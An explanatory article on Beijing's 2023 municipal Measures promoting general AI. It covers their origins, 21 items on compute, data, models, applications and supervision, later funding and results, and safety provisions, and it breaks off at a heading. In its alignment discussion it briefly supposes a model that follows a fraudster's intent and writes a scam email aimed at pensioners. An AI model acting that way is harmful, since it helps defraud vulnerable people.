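# Beijing's 2023 measures to promote innovation in general artificial intelligence

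## What the Measures are and where they came from

The Several Measures to Promote the Innovation and Development of General AI in Beijing (the Measures) are a policy document of Beijing's municipal government, not of China's national government, which news reports often call "Beijing". Their 21 items set out how the city will help local companies and research institutes build and use large models, which are AI models, such as those behind chatbots, that have very many parameters and are trained on large amounts of data. The city announced the document on 30 May 2023 at the closing ceremony of the Zhongguancun Forum, a science and technology conference, according to China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023).

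The Chinese term in the title, 通用人工智能, can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks, or general-purpose AI, which has many uses. The Beijing municipal government uses "AGI" in its English version. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence" in its translation of a later city plan, *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024). The neutral "general AI" allows either meaning.

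The 21 items fall into five parts. *植德人工智能月刊* (2023), a monthly digest of AI news from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, reproduces all the headings, which are outlined below.

| Part | Items | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (chips and data centres) | 1–3 | Commercial cloud capacity; new computing centres; a platform that schedules work across several clouds |
| Data | 4–6 | Training datasets; a data training base; a crowdsourcing platform for data labelling |
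| Models | 7–11 | Algorithms; data tools; model evaluation; basic software and hardware; new paths to general AI |
| Applications | 12–17 | Government services; medicine; scientific research; finance; autonomous driving; city management |
| Supervision | 18–21 | New regulatory procedures; guidance for companies; network security and personal data; research ethics |

Seventeen of the items deal with supplying, building or using the technology, and four with overseeing it. In the heading of the last part, Beijing promises an "inclusive and prudent" regulatory environment, a phrase Chinese officials often use for regulating lightly enough to leave room for new technology while watching its risks.

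### Issuer, date and legal force

According to Merits & Tree, the municipal government drew up the Measures and published them on its official website on 30 May 2023. The Measures are also sometimes dated 23 May, which is probably when the government signed them.

The public had only a week to comment on the draft. Jiang, in *China's capital Beijing to provide state-sponsored computing resources to AI firms*, reported that the city had posted it on a Friday and would take comments until the following Friday. A fuller reprint of the same story, Communications Today's *Beijing unveils new draft policy on Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a forum the city was to host at the end of the month, which places the consultation in May 2023. The final text followed within weeks and kept the draft's main points. Both versions name the same two public computing centres, for example, and promote the use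 of AI in healthcare, science, finance and autonomous driving.

*Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post by Heide on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the measures as a set of implementation guidelines for government bodies. The city's English version supports this description, since nearly every item opens with "Beijing shall" and so assigns the task to the city rather than to developers. That version contains no fines, licences or deadlines for companies. AI companies in China do have legal duties. For example, national procedures require providers of certain public AI services to submit them for a security assessment and register them through an algorithm filing. Item 19 offers the city's help with these procedures but does not create them.

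The word translated as "Measures" in the Beijing title is 措施, which means steps or actions. "Measures" is also the usual translation of 办法, which appears in the titles of many binding Chinese regulations, including the national rules on generative AI services that were in draft that spring. The English title can therefore make the Beijing document look like a binding regulation.

AGORA's *Measures for Promoting Innovation and Development of Artificial General Intelligence in Beijing* (2023), an entry in an online database of AI policies, contains a different error. It lists the Measures as "proposed" and "not yet enacted", and warns that its summary is machine-written and that no editor has reviewed it yet. The label is wrong if it means that the text is still a draft. It is true only in the sense that the Measures were not passed as a law, which the city never meant them to be. The city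 posted the final version on its website with an official explanation, and its agencies have treated it as settled policy ever since. In CSET's translation, the city's "AI+" plan of July 2024, a programme for bringing AI into fields from robotics to schooling, opens by naming the Measures as one of the documents it carries out. In September 2025 Fengtai, one of the city's districts, was drafting its own support policy for AI companies. Its drafting note, Beijing municipal government's *关于《丰台区支持人工智能科技创新和产业创新融合发展的若干措施》的起草说明*, lists the Measures among the six policies on which the draft is based.

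These citations also illustrate that the Measures have practical force mainly within government. City departments and districts can cite them as their authority for spending money on AI. Officials who ignore the Measures have to answer to their superiors, while companies that do so lose, at most, the support on offer.

### From ChatGPT to the Measures

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Beijing's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology responded on 13 February 2023 with a white paper on the local AI industry. The bureau promised to build an open-source framework and to help leading companies build a large model "benchmarked against ChatGPT", as TechNode's *Beijing city government announces plan to support AI development* (2023) translates it. Safety was a small part of these plans. According to China Daily's *北京:支持头部企业打造对标ChatGPT的大模型* (2023), the city would also explore ways of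 governing AI safety and the ethics of technology.

National backing came in late April. The Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, issues a short public summary, or readout, after its meetings. The April readout's only sentence on general AI called for attention to its development, for an innovation ecosystem around it, and for attention to preventing risks. Heide notes that no Politburo readout had promoted general AI before, and that earlier national documents seldom mentioned general systems.

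The term was seldom used before, but it was not new. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) points out that the State Council's 2017 national AI plan already included "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" in its account of new-generation AI. But that phrase described research topics in a long technical plan. When the Politburo uses the term, it tells every ministry and province what the leadership now cares about, so Heide's claim of a shift stands.

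The Measures repeat the Politburo's wording almost exactly. In the Chinese statement of purpose, as Merits & Tree gives it, the city pledges to build an innovation ecosystem (营造创新生态, identical in the readout) and to attach importance to risk prevention (重视风险防范, where the readout has 重视防范风险). Local officials routinely repeat central wording to show that they are carrying out instructions from above.

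The city had made its ChatGPT promise more than two months before the Politburo met, and in April it was already consulting on the wider AI plan to which the Measures belong. The readout therefore probably gave national political backing, and a vocabulary, to work the city had begun, and the Measures were not simply an order passed down. The draft Measures, a Partnership Plan that enlisted companies such as Alibaba and Baidu to supply compute, data and investment, and the final Measures all followed in May.

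*Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector* (Jin, 2023) describes parallel policies issued around the same time in Shanghai and Shenzhen, China's two other leading technology centres. Shenzhen's plan appeared one day after Beijing's and has 18 measures, which also begin with compute. Its title refers to AI broadly, while Beijing's refers specifically to general artificial intelligence.

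### Why the city matters

Beijing's policy deserves more attention than a municipal policy from almost anywhere else in China because so much of the country's AI industry is in the city. In October 2022 Beijing had 1,048 core AI companies, 29% of the national total, according to a February white paper reported by CGTN (2023). Huanqiu's *北京加快建设人工智能创新策源地* adds from the same paper that more than 40,000 people in the city worked on core AI technology, 60% of the national total. These are the city's own figures, from a document meant to advertise its strengths, and much depends on what counts as a core company. But even if they are well overstated, no other Chinese city had a better claim to be the centre of the field.

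The city is also home to two relevant research institutes. One is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which developed Wudao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, the model from which ChatGPT descends. Huanqiu called Wudao 2.0 the largest model in the world. Despite its size, the city's stated goal for 2023 was still to match ChatGPT.

The other is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which has the disputed term in its name. According to its brochure, *迈向通用人工智能* (World Robot Conference, 2026), Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision researcher formerly at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China in September 2020 to found it. In 2023 the institute and Peking University set up a national key laboratory for general AI, with Zhu as director. By the time the Politburo took up the term, the institute had been using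 it for more than two years.

Beijing also has a formal role in national policy. It is designated as a national pilot zone for both AI innovation and AI applications, and Heide observes that the municipal government works with national institutions to support the city's AI companies and institutes. Beijing's policy experiments may therefore have influence beyond the city, although the Measures do not require other cities to follow them.

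### The Implementation Plan

Beijing published the Measures on the same day as a broader document, the Implementation Plan, which sets out how the city meant to become an AI innovation hub "with global influence" between 2023 and 2025. The Measures are intended to carry out that plan, according to their opening lines. The plan covers the whole AI industry. Its official English version, *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Beijing municipal government, 2023), lists 16 tasks, ranging from domestic AI chips and deep-learning software to recruiting talent, helping companies list on the stock market and reviewing the ethics of high-risk research. The Measures set out more specific steps for the part of the plan that concerns general AI.

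The plan called for the core AI industry to reach 300 billion yuan (about $42 billion) by 2025 and to keep growing by at least 10% a year, and for related industries to exceed 1 trillion yuan. Because these are industrial targets, a boom in face recognition or factory software would count towards them just as much as progress towards more general systems.

The Chinese-language consultation draft of the Beijing municipal government's plan, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, lists four weaknesses holding the city back: too little original innovation, dependence on others for some core technologies, a shortage of top-level talent, and scattered commercial applications. Much of the plan and the Measures addresses these weaknesses, especially the support for domestic chips and software.

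By its own account, the city easily passed the main target. In January 2026 Yang Xiuling, director of the municipal development and reform commission, said the core industry was expected to reach 450 billion yuan for 2025, with more than 2,500 companies, according to a report that Webull carried. Yang said both figures were about half of the national total. It is unclear how much of this the plan caused, because AI investment surged worldwide in the same years. Wang (2026) reports a new action plan that aims to push the core industry past 1 trillion yuan within two years, which would require growth of nearly 50% a year from a base of 450 billion.

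### The Chinese and English versions

Readers who don't know Chinese will usually read the city's own English version of the Measures, which is also the text AGORA stores. This version is abridged, and parts of it are confusing. Under most of the 21 items, the explanation begins with "The Implementation Plan", as if the steps came from that plan rather than the Measures. The headings of the application items refer to "AGI technologies" in government services, medicine and other fields, while the Chinese headings give only the field.

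The omissions matter more, because the English version of the Measures leaves out the most specific passages on safety. Heide, who worked from the Chinese documents, reports that the city is interested in research on "intent alignment", which means making a model do what its users or developers mean it to do. Heide also found that the city wants independent, non-profit bodies to create tests for models, and requires security assessments for models with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning those able to sway public opinion on a large scale. The English version includes none of this. Its only text on safety is a few general lines on evaluation, data protection and research ethics.

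The English version of the Implementation Plan has similar gaps, leaving out the 300 billion yuan target and the other numbers. One of the five goals in the Chinese version is to push forward "domestic substitution" (国产替代), the replacement of foreign technology with Chinese products. The English version translates this as "a series of independent accomplishments".

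## How the Measures support compute, data, models and applications

Most of items 1 to 17 cover something that developers of large models need but may struggle to get alone, such as chips, clean training data or a first customer. The city offers to organise the supply and mostly leaves companies and research institutes to build the models.

### Compute

Training a large model can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and few start-ups or university laboratories own that many. The city describes its need for compute as "urgent" (紧迫) in the Chinese heading of item 1, which Merits & Tree reproduces. The quickest remedy is to rent existing capacity. Under item 1's "computing power partnership program", the city works with cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet.

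In item 2, the city promises to press ahead with two projects to build new computing capacity, the Beijing AI Public Computing Power Center and the Beijing Digital Economy Computing Power Center.

Item 3 aims to use this capacity efficiently. Cloud companies run different chips and software, so a developer who needs more than one of them may have to adapt the same work for each. The city plans a single platform to manage the clouds as one pool. It also wants faster optical links between local computing clusters and closer coordination with computing centres in the surrounding region.

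These items should make it easier for developers to access compute, but they do not entitle developers to a particular amount. The Beijing municipal government's English version of the Measures contains no quota, price or order of priority.

### Data

The second shortage is of good training data, especially in Chinese. Under item 4, the city will assemble Chinese corpora for pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Merits & Tree comments that most AI developers were also having trouble showing that their training data came from lawful sources. To address this, the city will have institutions combine and clean Chinese text into an open dataset that developers can safely use. It also promises to make more use of the data that public bodies already hold, with better cleaning and privacy protection, and to let developers buy other data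 through legally established exchanges.

Items 5 and 6 concern annotation, the work of labelling data so that a model can learn from it. Under item 5, the city plans a data training base, more and better annotation, and commercial partnerships between data contributors and model developers. Item 6 provides for a crowdsourcing platform for "fine-grained" labelling, with incentives to attract professionals. Some data, such as medical scans, can't be labelled by untrained workers.

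### Models

Items 7, 8, 10 and 11 support research and shared tools, while item 9 provides for testing models, which also concerns safety. Item 7 covers algorithms, including methods for reasoning and parallel training, which splits the work of training a model among many chips. More efficient training would also ease the compute shortage by letting developers do more with the same chips. Item 8 covers software for cleaning, classifying and labelling data and for reviewing its content.

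In Item 10, the city offers to support the software that makes AI chips usable. This includes compilers, which translate a program into instructions for a particular chip, and software that lets many chips train one model together. The city also offers to support work on making hardware and software compatible. Chip makers need this software to win over developers, even if their chips are fast. The support matters most for newer chip makers, because most developers are used to the software of Nvidia, the dominant American supplier.

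Under Item 11, the most forward-looking item, the city will support basic theory and "new paths" to general AI. These paths are general agents, which carry out varied tasks on their own; embodied AI, which controls a physical body such as a robot; and brain-inspired AI. The item is aimed mainly at research institutes, and a company building a chatbot in 2023 would have gained little from it.

### Applications

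Items 12 to 17 give developers users and places to test their products. In government services, the city wants models to answer questions about policy, handle complaints and simplify applications. Medical uses include directing patients to the right service and assisting with diagnosis and treatment. In science, the city will encourage laboratories to use AI to search for new materials and drugs. Financial institutions are to let developers compete for tasks such as risk control, investment advice and customer support. For autonomous driving, the city will support research on combining data from different sensors and help developers share driving datasets. In city management, large models are to support official decisions through an "urban brain". According to the Chinese headings, the city will "promote" (推动) demonstration uses in government, finance and city management, but only "explore"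 (探索) them in medicine, science and driving. The English version blurs this difference in commitment.

### The Partnership Plan

Many details that commentators attribute to the Measures come from the Partnership Plan, which the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology and two other agencies launched earlier in May 2023. The documents overlap because item 1 of the Measures relies on the plan's compute partnership. Heide summarises them together and does not always say which one a detail comes from.

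The plan has partners for compute, data, models, applications and investment. The first batch had 39 partners, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing enlists Chinese Big Tech firms Alibaba, Baidu to boost AI models*. Baidu, Alibaba and the security company 360 joined as model partners, and other companies could apply or wait for an invitation. The two compute partners were Alibaba Cloud and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center. Heide counts nine initial data partners, including the city's Beijing Big Data Centre.

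The plan is also more specific about who benefits. The city would reserve compute for teams training large models and for start-ups adapting them to particular industries, according to Shen Yu's press digest of June 2023. It would also release open datasets for medicine, education, government and office software. The agencies aimed for more than ten commercial applications a year.

| Detail | Where it comes from |
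|---|---|
| Two named public computing centres | Measures, item 2 |
| One platform for several clouds | Measures, item 3 |
| Crowdsourcing platform for labelling | Measures, item 6 |
| 39 first partners, with two for compute and nine for data | Partnership Plan |
| Compute reserved for model teams and start-ups | Partnership Plan |
| More than ten applications a year | Partnership Plan |
| Cooperation with cloud companies | Both |
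| Use of computing capacity around Beijing | Both |

The Partnership Plan has lasted. City agencies promised to deepen it in their "AI+" plan of July 2024, and the city promises to improve it in its digital economy plan through 2030, *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划*.

### Do the compute items reflect US export controls?

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips. Heide argues that the Beijing documents show these controls taking effect, because the city calls its compute needs urgent and plans to use capacity in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. This could mean that local companies were already running short. Heide concludes that the controls were "stymieing a new plank of Chinese industrial policy".

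The Measures are good evidence of a compute shortage but give little indication of its cause. Neither the English version nor the Chinese headings mention export controls, the United States or foreign suppliers. After ChatGPT's release, developers around the world were competing for the same chips, so Beijing would probably have been short of them even without export controls. The plan to use capacity outside the city is even weaker evidence of the cause, because data centres also need a great deal of electricity. The city's digital economy plan gives access to renewable power as a reason for building clusters in the surrounding region and further west.

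Item 10, on software for AI chips, is better evidence for Heide's reading, especially alongside the Implementation Plan's goal of replacing foreign technology. Later policies also support it. Beijing's Haidian district has proposed subsidies for using domestic chips, and in January 2026 the city announced it would build a cluster of 100,000 of them. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but the controls made the need much more urgent. Heide's more cautious claim, that the controls "likely heightened" the difficulty of getting compute, is therefore well supported, but the claim that the shortage is a "clear signal" of their effect is too strong.

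### Where the money is

The English version of the Measures includes no sums of money, but it is abridged, so the full text might include some. Merits & Tree, which worked from the Chinese texts, reports numerical targets only for the Implementation Plan. Shenzhen's plan, by contrast, came with a group of AI funds worth 100 billion yuan, according to Shen.

Beijing published funding amounts later, in other documents. The "AI+" plan, which CSET translated, offers up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) for a major application project. The city chooses teams by open competition, one for each of five "benchmark" projects and up to three for each pilot. The plan also introduces vouchers that reduce the cost of using or adapting a large model, limited to 100 million yuan a year across the city. In April 2025, the city offered eligible software companies up to 30 million yuan for building AI services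 (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Unveils Eight Measures to Boost AI's Support for Real Economy*, 2025). A month later, it announced 16 more measures, with incentives for industrial models and agents (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Unveils 16 Measures to Boost AI-driven Industry Upgrades*, 2025).

The districts have their own budgets. In February 2025, Haidian, home to many of the city's AI companies, published a draft policy for consultation, *中关村科学城加快建设具有全球影响力人工智能产业高地的若干措施*, which proposed spending up to 300 million yuan a year on compute subsidies. A large-model company would be able to recover up to 50% of what it paid for domestic compute, to a maximum of 20 million yuan a year.

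The subsidy could cover half of a company's bill, up to 20 million yuan. A company with a bill of 40 million yuan would reach that maximum, while one with a bill of 60 million would still receive 20 million, or a third of its costs. The subsidy therefore covers the largest share of costs for small and medium-sized developers, although the district could relax the limit for major projects. If every recipient claimed the maximum, the annual budget would cover 15 companies.

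Several other parts of the Haidian draft proposed funding amounts for ideas in the Measures. For example, the builder of an annotation base could receive up to 100 million yuan, and the supplier of a useful dataset could receive up to 30% of the sale price, capped at 3 million yuan. These amounts come from a consultation draft and may differ from what Haidian later paid.

Other districts offer much less. In a 2025 draft for the city's "sub-centre" in the eastern suburbs, *北京城市副中心关于支持“人工智能+”创新发展的若干措施*, officials proposed to cover up to 30% of a compute contract, up to 500,000 yuan per company a year. A bill of about 1.7 million yuan would reach that limit. The subsidy could help a business that uses AI models, but would make almost no difference to one that trains them.

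Zhang Jinrui of the Bureau of Economy and Information Technology announced in January 2026 that Beijing had allocated over 700 million yuan in compute subsidies since 2023, according to China Daily (2026). Zhang said this had cut costs by more than 15% for nearly 100 companies. The average subsidy is a little over 7 million yuan per company. If the subsidies account for the whole saving, the companies' combined compute bill was around 4.7 billion yuan over the period, and they paid most of it themselves.

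### What the city built

Both computing centres in item 2 now exist. The first opened in late 2023 as the Beijing AI Public Computing Platform. Its operator, the state-backed Beijing Energy Holding, said the platform would relieve an "acute shortage" of compute at universities, research institutes and smaller companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing launches state-backed AI platform to meet country’s rising demand*.

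The platform grew faster than planned. It started with 500 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second), and the operator aimed to reach 1,500 by early 2024. By March 2024 it had 3,500, and a year later more than 10,000, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025). The city compares this to five million laptops. It also equals about 32,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which were commonly used to train models in 2023, assuming the city counts the 16-bit arithmetic usual in AI training.

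Builders completed the second centre, in Chaoyang district, by February 2025, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Construction of Beijing Digital Economy Computing Power Center Completed* (2025). The city now plans to have about 200,000 petaflops by 2027, using large clusters in Hebei and Tianjin and supplies from provinces further west.

The single platform for several clouds has taken longer. In *Beijing is stepping up AI hub ambitions*, the research firm China Policy says the city's computing infrastructure was still "fragmented and decentralised" when Beijing drew up its 2024–2027 computing plan. The digital economy plan still includes building a central hub for scheduling compute. The city has made some progress on efficiency, however. Zhang put the utilisation of its computing capacity at over 85%.

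Progress on data is harder to judge. By December 2024 the city had opened a corpus of Chinese internet text to developers and launched a pilot area for new data rules, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Accelerates to Become an AI-Driven City* (2024). But the 2024 "AI+" plan still describes the data training base as something to build, and the digital economy plan does the same for "high-end" annotation bases. Wang reports that the January 2026 action plan sets a goal of at least 100 petabytes (100 million gigabytes) of new high-quality data within about two years. Volume is easy to check, but a volume target favors video over text and is a poor measure of whether the data improve a model.

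Beijing has many AI applications. In June 2024 one of its development zones introduced a large-model platform for government departments, and self-driving taxis began a commercial pilot at Daxing airport. The Beijing Municipal Government also lists unmanned patrol cars and a system that identifies birds in a nature park. These may be useful, but a bird-recognition system is a specialised tool and doesn't show that the city is using general AI.

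### How the industry grew

The city estimates that its core AI industry exceeded the Implementation Plan's 2025 target by half. The number of companies seems to have more than doubled between October 2022 and late 2024, when the city counted about 2,200. Part of that growth may come from a looser definition, since the 2022 count covers "core" AI companies and the 2024 count covers "AI-related" ones.

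Beijing has 19 of China's 50 most valuable AI companies, 16 of them in Haidian, according to a Hurun Research Institute ranking reported in the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Leads in China's Top 50 AI Companies List* (2026). Wang reports that Doubao, a chatbot from the Beijing company ByteDance, had 172 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025.

This growth cannot be credited to the Measures alone, because Beijing already led the field in China and was already backing rivals to ChatGPT, and AI investment was surging worldwide. The Beijing Municipal Government's *ZGC Inno-tech Calls for Submission of Projects All over Globe for Competition* (2023) reports that Haidian announced its own support for large models in the same month as the Measures. Shanghai and Shenzhen had similar policies, so comparing Beijing with them does not show how it would have fared without one.

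The city's compute subsidies were also small next to the industry they supported. The 700 million yuan it allocated over about three years is less than 0.2% of the core industry's estimated size in 2025 alone. The Measures may have contributed little even to the two computing centres, since the city was already planning them when it wrote the draft.

The Measures could still have substantially helped some companies. ByteDance has its own data centres and probably needed little help. A start-up such as Zhipu AI, which signed a cooperation deal with Beijing Energy Holding when the public platform opened, is a more likely beneficiary. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare companies that received subsidised compute with similar companies that did not, and the totals Zhang announced are too general for that.

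## What the Measures say about safety, evaluation and alignment

Besides helping developers with compute and data, the city will support benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, and an open platform where developers can test their models automatically (item 9). According to the English version from the Beijing Municipal Government (2023), the benchmarks are to cover several "modalities", such as text and images, and several unspecified "dimensions".

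Heide reports that the city wants independent, non-profit bodies to be responsible for the benchmarks. This would help because a developer that writes its own benchmark can choose questions its model answers well. But non-profits can have their own interests too. For example, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which developed Wudao 2.0, is a non-profit.

Neither Heide's account nor the English version mentions tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Ordinary benchmarks are poor at revealing these risks because they count every gain in ability as an improvement. A model that answers more chemistry questions correctly scores higher, whereas someone testing for dangerous capabilities would ask which questions those were and whether the developer's safeguards would stop a malicious user from getting the answers.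 The unlisted "dimensions" leave room for such tests, but item 9 seems mainly about performance.

The Implementation Plan goes a little further, according to the law firm Merits & Tree, by calling for research on benchmarks for the trustworthiness of algorithms and for a system that grades AI by trustworthiness. The firm discusses these proposals under data and privacy, which suggests that the authorities were thinking more about everyday reliability than catastrophic misuse.

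Later local documents treat safety and ability as separate subjects for testing. In its draft policy of February 2025, Haidian district listed platforms for evaluating large models and platforms for safety and ethics as separate items it proposed to support. In May 2026 the Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation issued a standard for testing the visual cognitive ability of general AI in the home, and the standard's title refers only to ability.

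### Intent alignment and value alignment

The Chinese phrase behind Heide's "intent alignment" is 人类意图对齐, literally "alignment with human intent". Heide lists it under safety and oversight without an item number, but it most likely comes from item 7, on algorithms. Alignment would fit among the topics in the English version of that item, which covers parallel training, reasoning and techniques for "optimizing parameters". It would be out of place in items 18 to 21, which deal with regulatory procedures, data protection and ethics review. Merits & Tree summarises those procedures in some detail and never mentions alignment.

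If so, the city listed intent alignment as a way of tuning models rather than as a safety goal. Such tuning had commercial value. A model fresh from pre-training has learned only to predict likely text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers make it useful by training it further on examples of good answers, and often on people's ratings of its output. In 2023 researchers commonly called this further training alignment, and no company could have matched ChatGPT without it.

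Heide is still right that intent alignment matters for safety. A model that misunderstands its instructions can do damage by accident, and one that ignores an instruction to stop is worse. But a model can follow its user's intent perfectly and still do harm. If a fraudster asks for an email to trick pensioners into revealing their bank details, a model aligned only with the user's intent will write a convincing one. To refuse, it needs another constraint, either from its developer or from values it has learned.

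Value alignment is meant to supply that constraint by making a model's behaviour fit human or social values. It is not mentioned in the Chinese headings, the English version or Heide's summary, although researchers in the city were working on the broader idea of alignment. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), from Peking University, defines alignment as making AI systems behave in line with both human intentions and human values, and divides it into four aims: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. *The Tong Test*, a proposal for evaluating AGI in a virtual environment, would test a system's values as well as its abilities.

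Value alignment also raises the question of whose values a model should follow. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* reports that the Chinese government sponsors research on putting "values" into AI, partly for safety and partly so that advanced systems reflect the needs of the people and the state. When Beijing wrote the Measures, national regulators had already drafted rules requiring AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" (*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023). Beijing's developers therefore had to make their models respect official values whether or not the city mentioned value alignment.

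### What the city adds to national rules

The four supervision items mostly offer help. Under item 18, the city will run pilots of inclusive and prudent supervision in key parts of Zhongguancun, its main technology zone. The item does not specify which rules, if any, the pilots would relax. Item 19 promises companies regular contact with officials and guidance on national procedures. Item 20 covers network security and personal data, and emphasizes making clear who is responsible for what. Item 21 provides for training in research ethics and a public platform to support ethics reviews.

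The security assessments that Heide reports for models with "social mobilisation capabilities" come from national rules rather than from the city. Since 2018 China has required such assessments for internet services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and the April 2023 draft rules on generative AI extended them to AI services for the public. Merits & Tree describes the city as guiding companies to apply for assessments "as required" (按规定), which also suggests that the duties already existed.

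Suppose a start-up in Haidian is preparing to release a chatbot to the public in late 2023. The final national rules on generative AI took effect that August. The table shows what those rules require of the start-up and what the city offers in addition.

| Subject | National rules | Beijing's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | Assess the service and submit the results before launch | Advice on testing tools and on the application |
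| Algorithm filing | Register the algorithm with the regulator | Help with the procedure |
| Generated content | Meet content rules and label output where required | No separate requirement |
| Personal data | Comply with national data protection law | Guidance on responsibilities and security management |
| Research ethics | Follow national rules on ethics review where they apply | Training and a support platform |

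The city's help could be valuable to the start-up, because a small company may have no lawyers who know these procedures, and a delay in registering would push back its launch.

Some local authorities later proposed paying companies for compliance. Under a 2025 draft for Beijing's sub-centre, a company that registered a generative AI service with the national internet regulator could receive up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000). Registering a "deep synthesis" algorithm, the kind used to generate or alter media, could earn up to 200,000 yuan. Both rewards also required the product to work well in practice, and no company could receive more than 1 million yuan a year. The payments would encourage registration, but they appear in the draft's article on developing model products, which suggests that officials were treating a completed registration partly as a sign of industrial success.

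### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 can mean either safety or security. In English, AI safety usually means preventing AI systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Security usually means protecting something, such as a computer network or a state, against attack or disruption. The two overlap, but a company with excellent network security can still have a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

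The term 安全评估 can refer to two kinds of test. In national regulation, it is the "security assessment" that the imaginary start-up must complete. In *M3-SafetyBench*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues use it for a research benchmark that tests the safety of Chinese language models in both general use and education. They divide 安全 into "content safety" and "functional safety". Beijing's natural science foundation partly funded the work.

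Heide links the Beijing documents to a statement by Xi Jinping, China's leader, calling for "a raised level of AI safety governance". Xi made the statement at a meeting of the Communist Party's National Security Commission on 30 May 2023, the day the city published the Measures. In its English report, the state news agency Xinhua translated the phrase as "security governance". Given the setting, "security" is probably closer to the main meaning, although the Chinese phrase can also include the safety of AI systems.

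What "safe" or "secure" means in the Measures depends on the item. Item 20 is mainly about network security. The "secure and dependable tools" of item 18 are trustworthy software and computing resources, and in Chinese industrial policy such wording often favours domestic suppliers. The "safe and compliant" training data that Merits & Tree describes is data that developers can lawfully use. Item 19 comes closest to AI safety in the English sense, since the tests and assessments it refers to can catch harmful output, but much of the concern there is still with content. The April 2023 draft rules covered accuracy, intellectual property and privacy, according to the summary in AGORA's entry (2023).

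The Measures address AI safety if the term includes harmful content, privacy and network security. There is little basis for saying that they address catastrophic misuse or loss of control over advanced systems.

### Did the Measures foreshadow national policy?

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, argued in 2024 that China's local AI policies mainly promote development, but that their safety provisions may foreshadow national ones.

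The first half fits the Measures well. When the Measures came out, Merits & Tree, which advises companies on complying with such policies, similarly observed that even the provisions on risk put industrial development first, with the government guiding companies towards compliance.

The second half is harder to support, because several of the provisions followed national policy. The draft national rules of April 2023 already required security assessments and algorithm filing, and Merits & Tree's summary uses the same Chinese phrases for these steps as the draft. Item 18, which supports secure and dependable tools, also resembles Article 3 of the draft, which encourages the use of secure and reliable software, computing and data. Ethics review had national backing too. Merits & Tree reports that the science ministry released draft rules on it for comment in April, and that the industry ministry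 set up an ethics committee on 16 May, two weeks before the city published the Measures.

Similar provisions elsewhere in China are not good evidence of Beijing's influence either. Shenzhen included stronger safety supervision (安全监管) in a plan it published one day after Beijing's Measures, which left almost no time to copy the final text. The two cities were more likely responding to the same national signals, including the Politburo's call in April to prevent risks.

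Evaluation is the part of the Measures that most plausibly foreshadowed national policy. Beijing called for model benchmarks in May 2023, and a national standard on evaluating large models followed in February 2025. This sequence is weak evidence that Beijing influenced the standard, because developers and governments around the world were building benchmarks in those years. The standard's main metrics, set out in the Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), concern how well models understand and generate content, so any influence probably came from what the Measures said about performance.

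Beijing's city government had wanted independent non-profits to write safety tests, but a research centre under the industry ministry leads the national work. According to BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, the ministry has started building a safety benchmark to deal with problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The centre has invited companies and experts to join.

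In September 2024 Beijing gained a laboratory for AI safety and governance, a larger commitment to safety than anything in the Measures, which provide for a model-testing platform and an ethics platform but no safety laboratory. That month, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a national AI Safety Governance Framework that discusses weapons-related misuse and the possible loss of human control over future AI, neither of which has a clear precedent in the Measures. By then, several governments had set up AI safety institutes and held international summits on AI safety, so the city and national authorities had other examples to follow.

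Safety has also become more prominent in statements by China's leaders. In April 2025, Xi called for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction, as quoted in Tang Jie's Huanqiu article. That July, the government's global AI governance plan included the goal of keeping AI "safe, reliable, controllable, and fair", in Sinocism's (2025) translation. These goals are too general to trace to a municipal document.

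The evidence of influence is stronger within Beijing. The sub-centre's draft, which rewards registration, lists the Implementation Plan among the policies it carries out. In 2026 Beijing's human resources bureau made "AI safety governance" one of four specialisms in which AI engineers can earn professional titles, alongside research, hardware and applications. The specialism includes ethics review and testing data, algorithms, models and content for risks. Engineers who do this work can earn the same four grades of title as those who build the models.

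## What the Measures show about official AGI ambitions

Analysts disagree about whether the Measures are a sign that Chinese officials want to build AGI. Part of the disagreement comes from the Chinese term in the title, which the Beijing Municipal Government translates as "AGI" and CSET's translators as "general purpose" AI. The translators explain their choice in a note to the city's *Beijing Municipal Implementation Plan for Promoting the Innovative Development of Future Industries* (September 2023). In their view, Chinese writers usually use the term for broadly capable AI, whereas "AGI" implies AI that resembles human cognition.

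### Testing the translations

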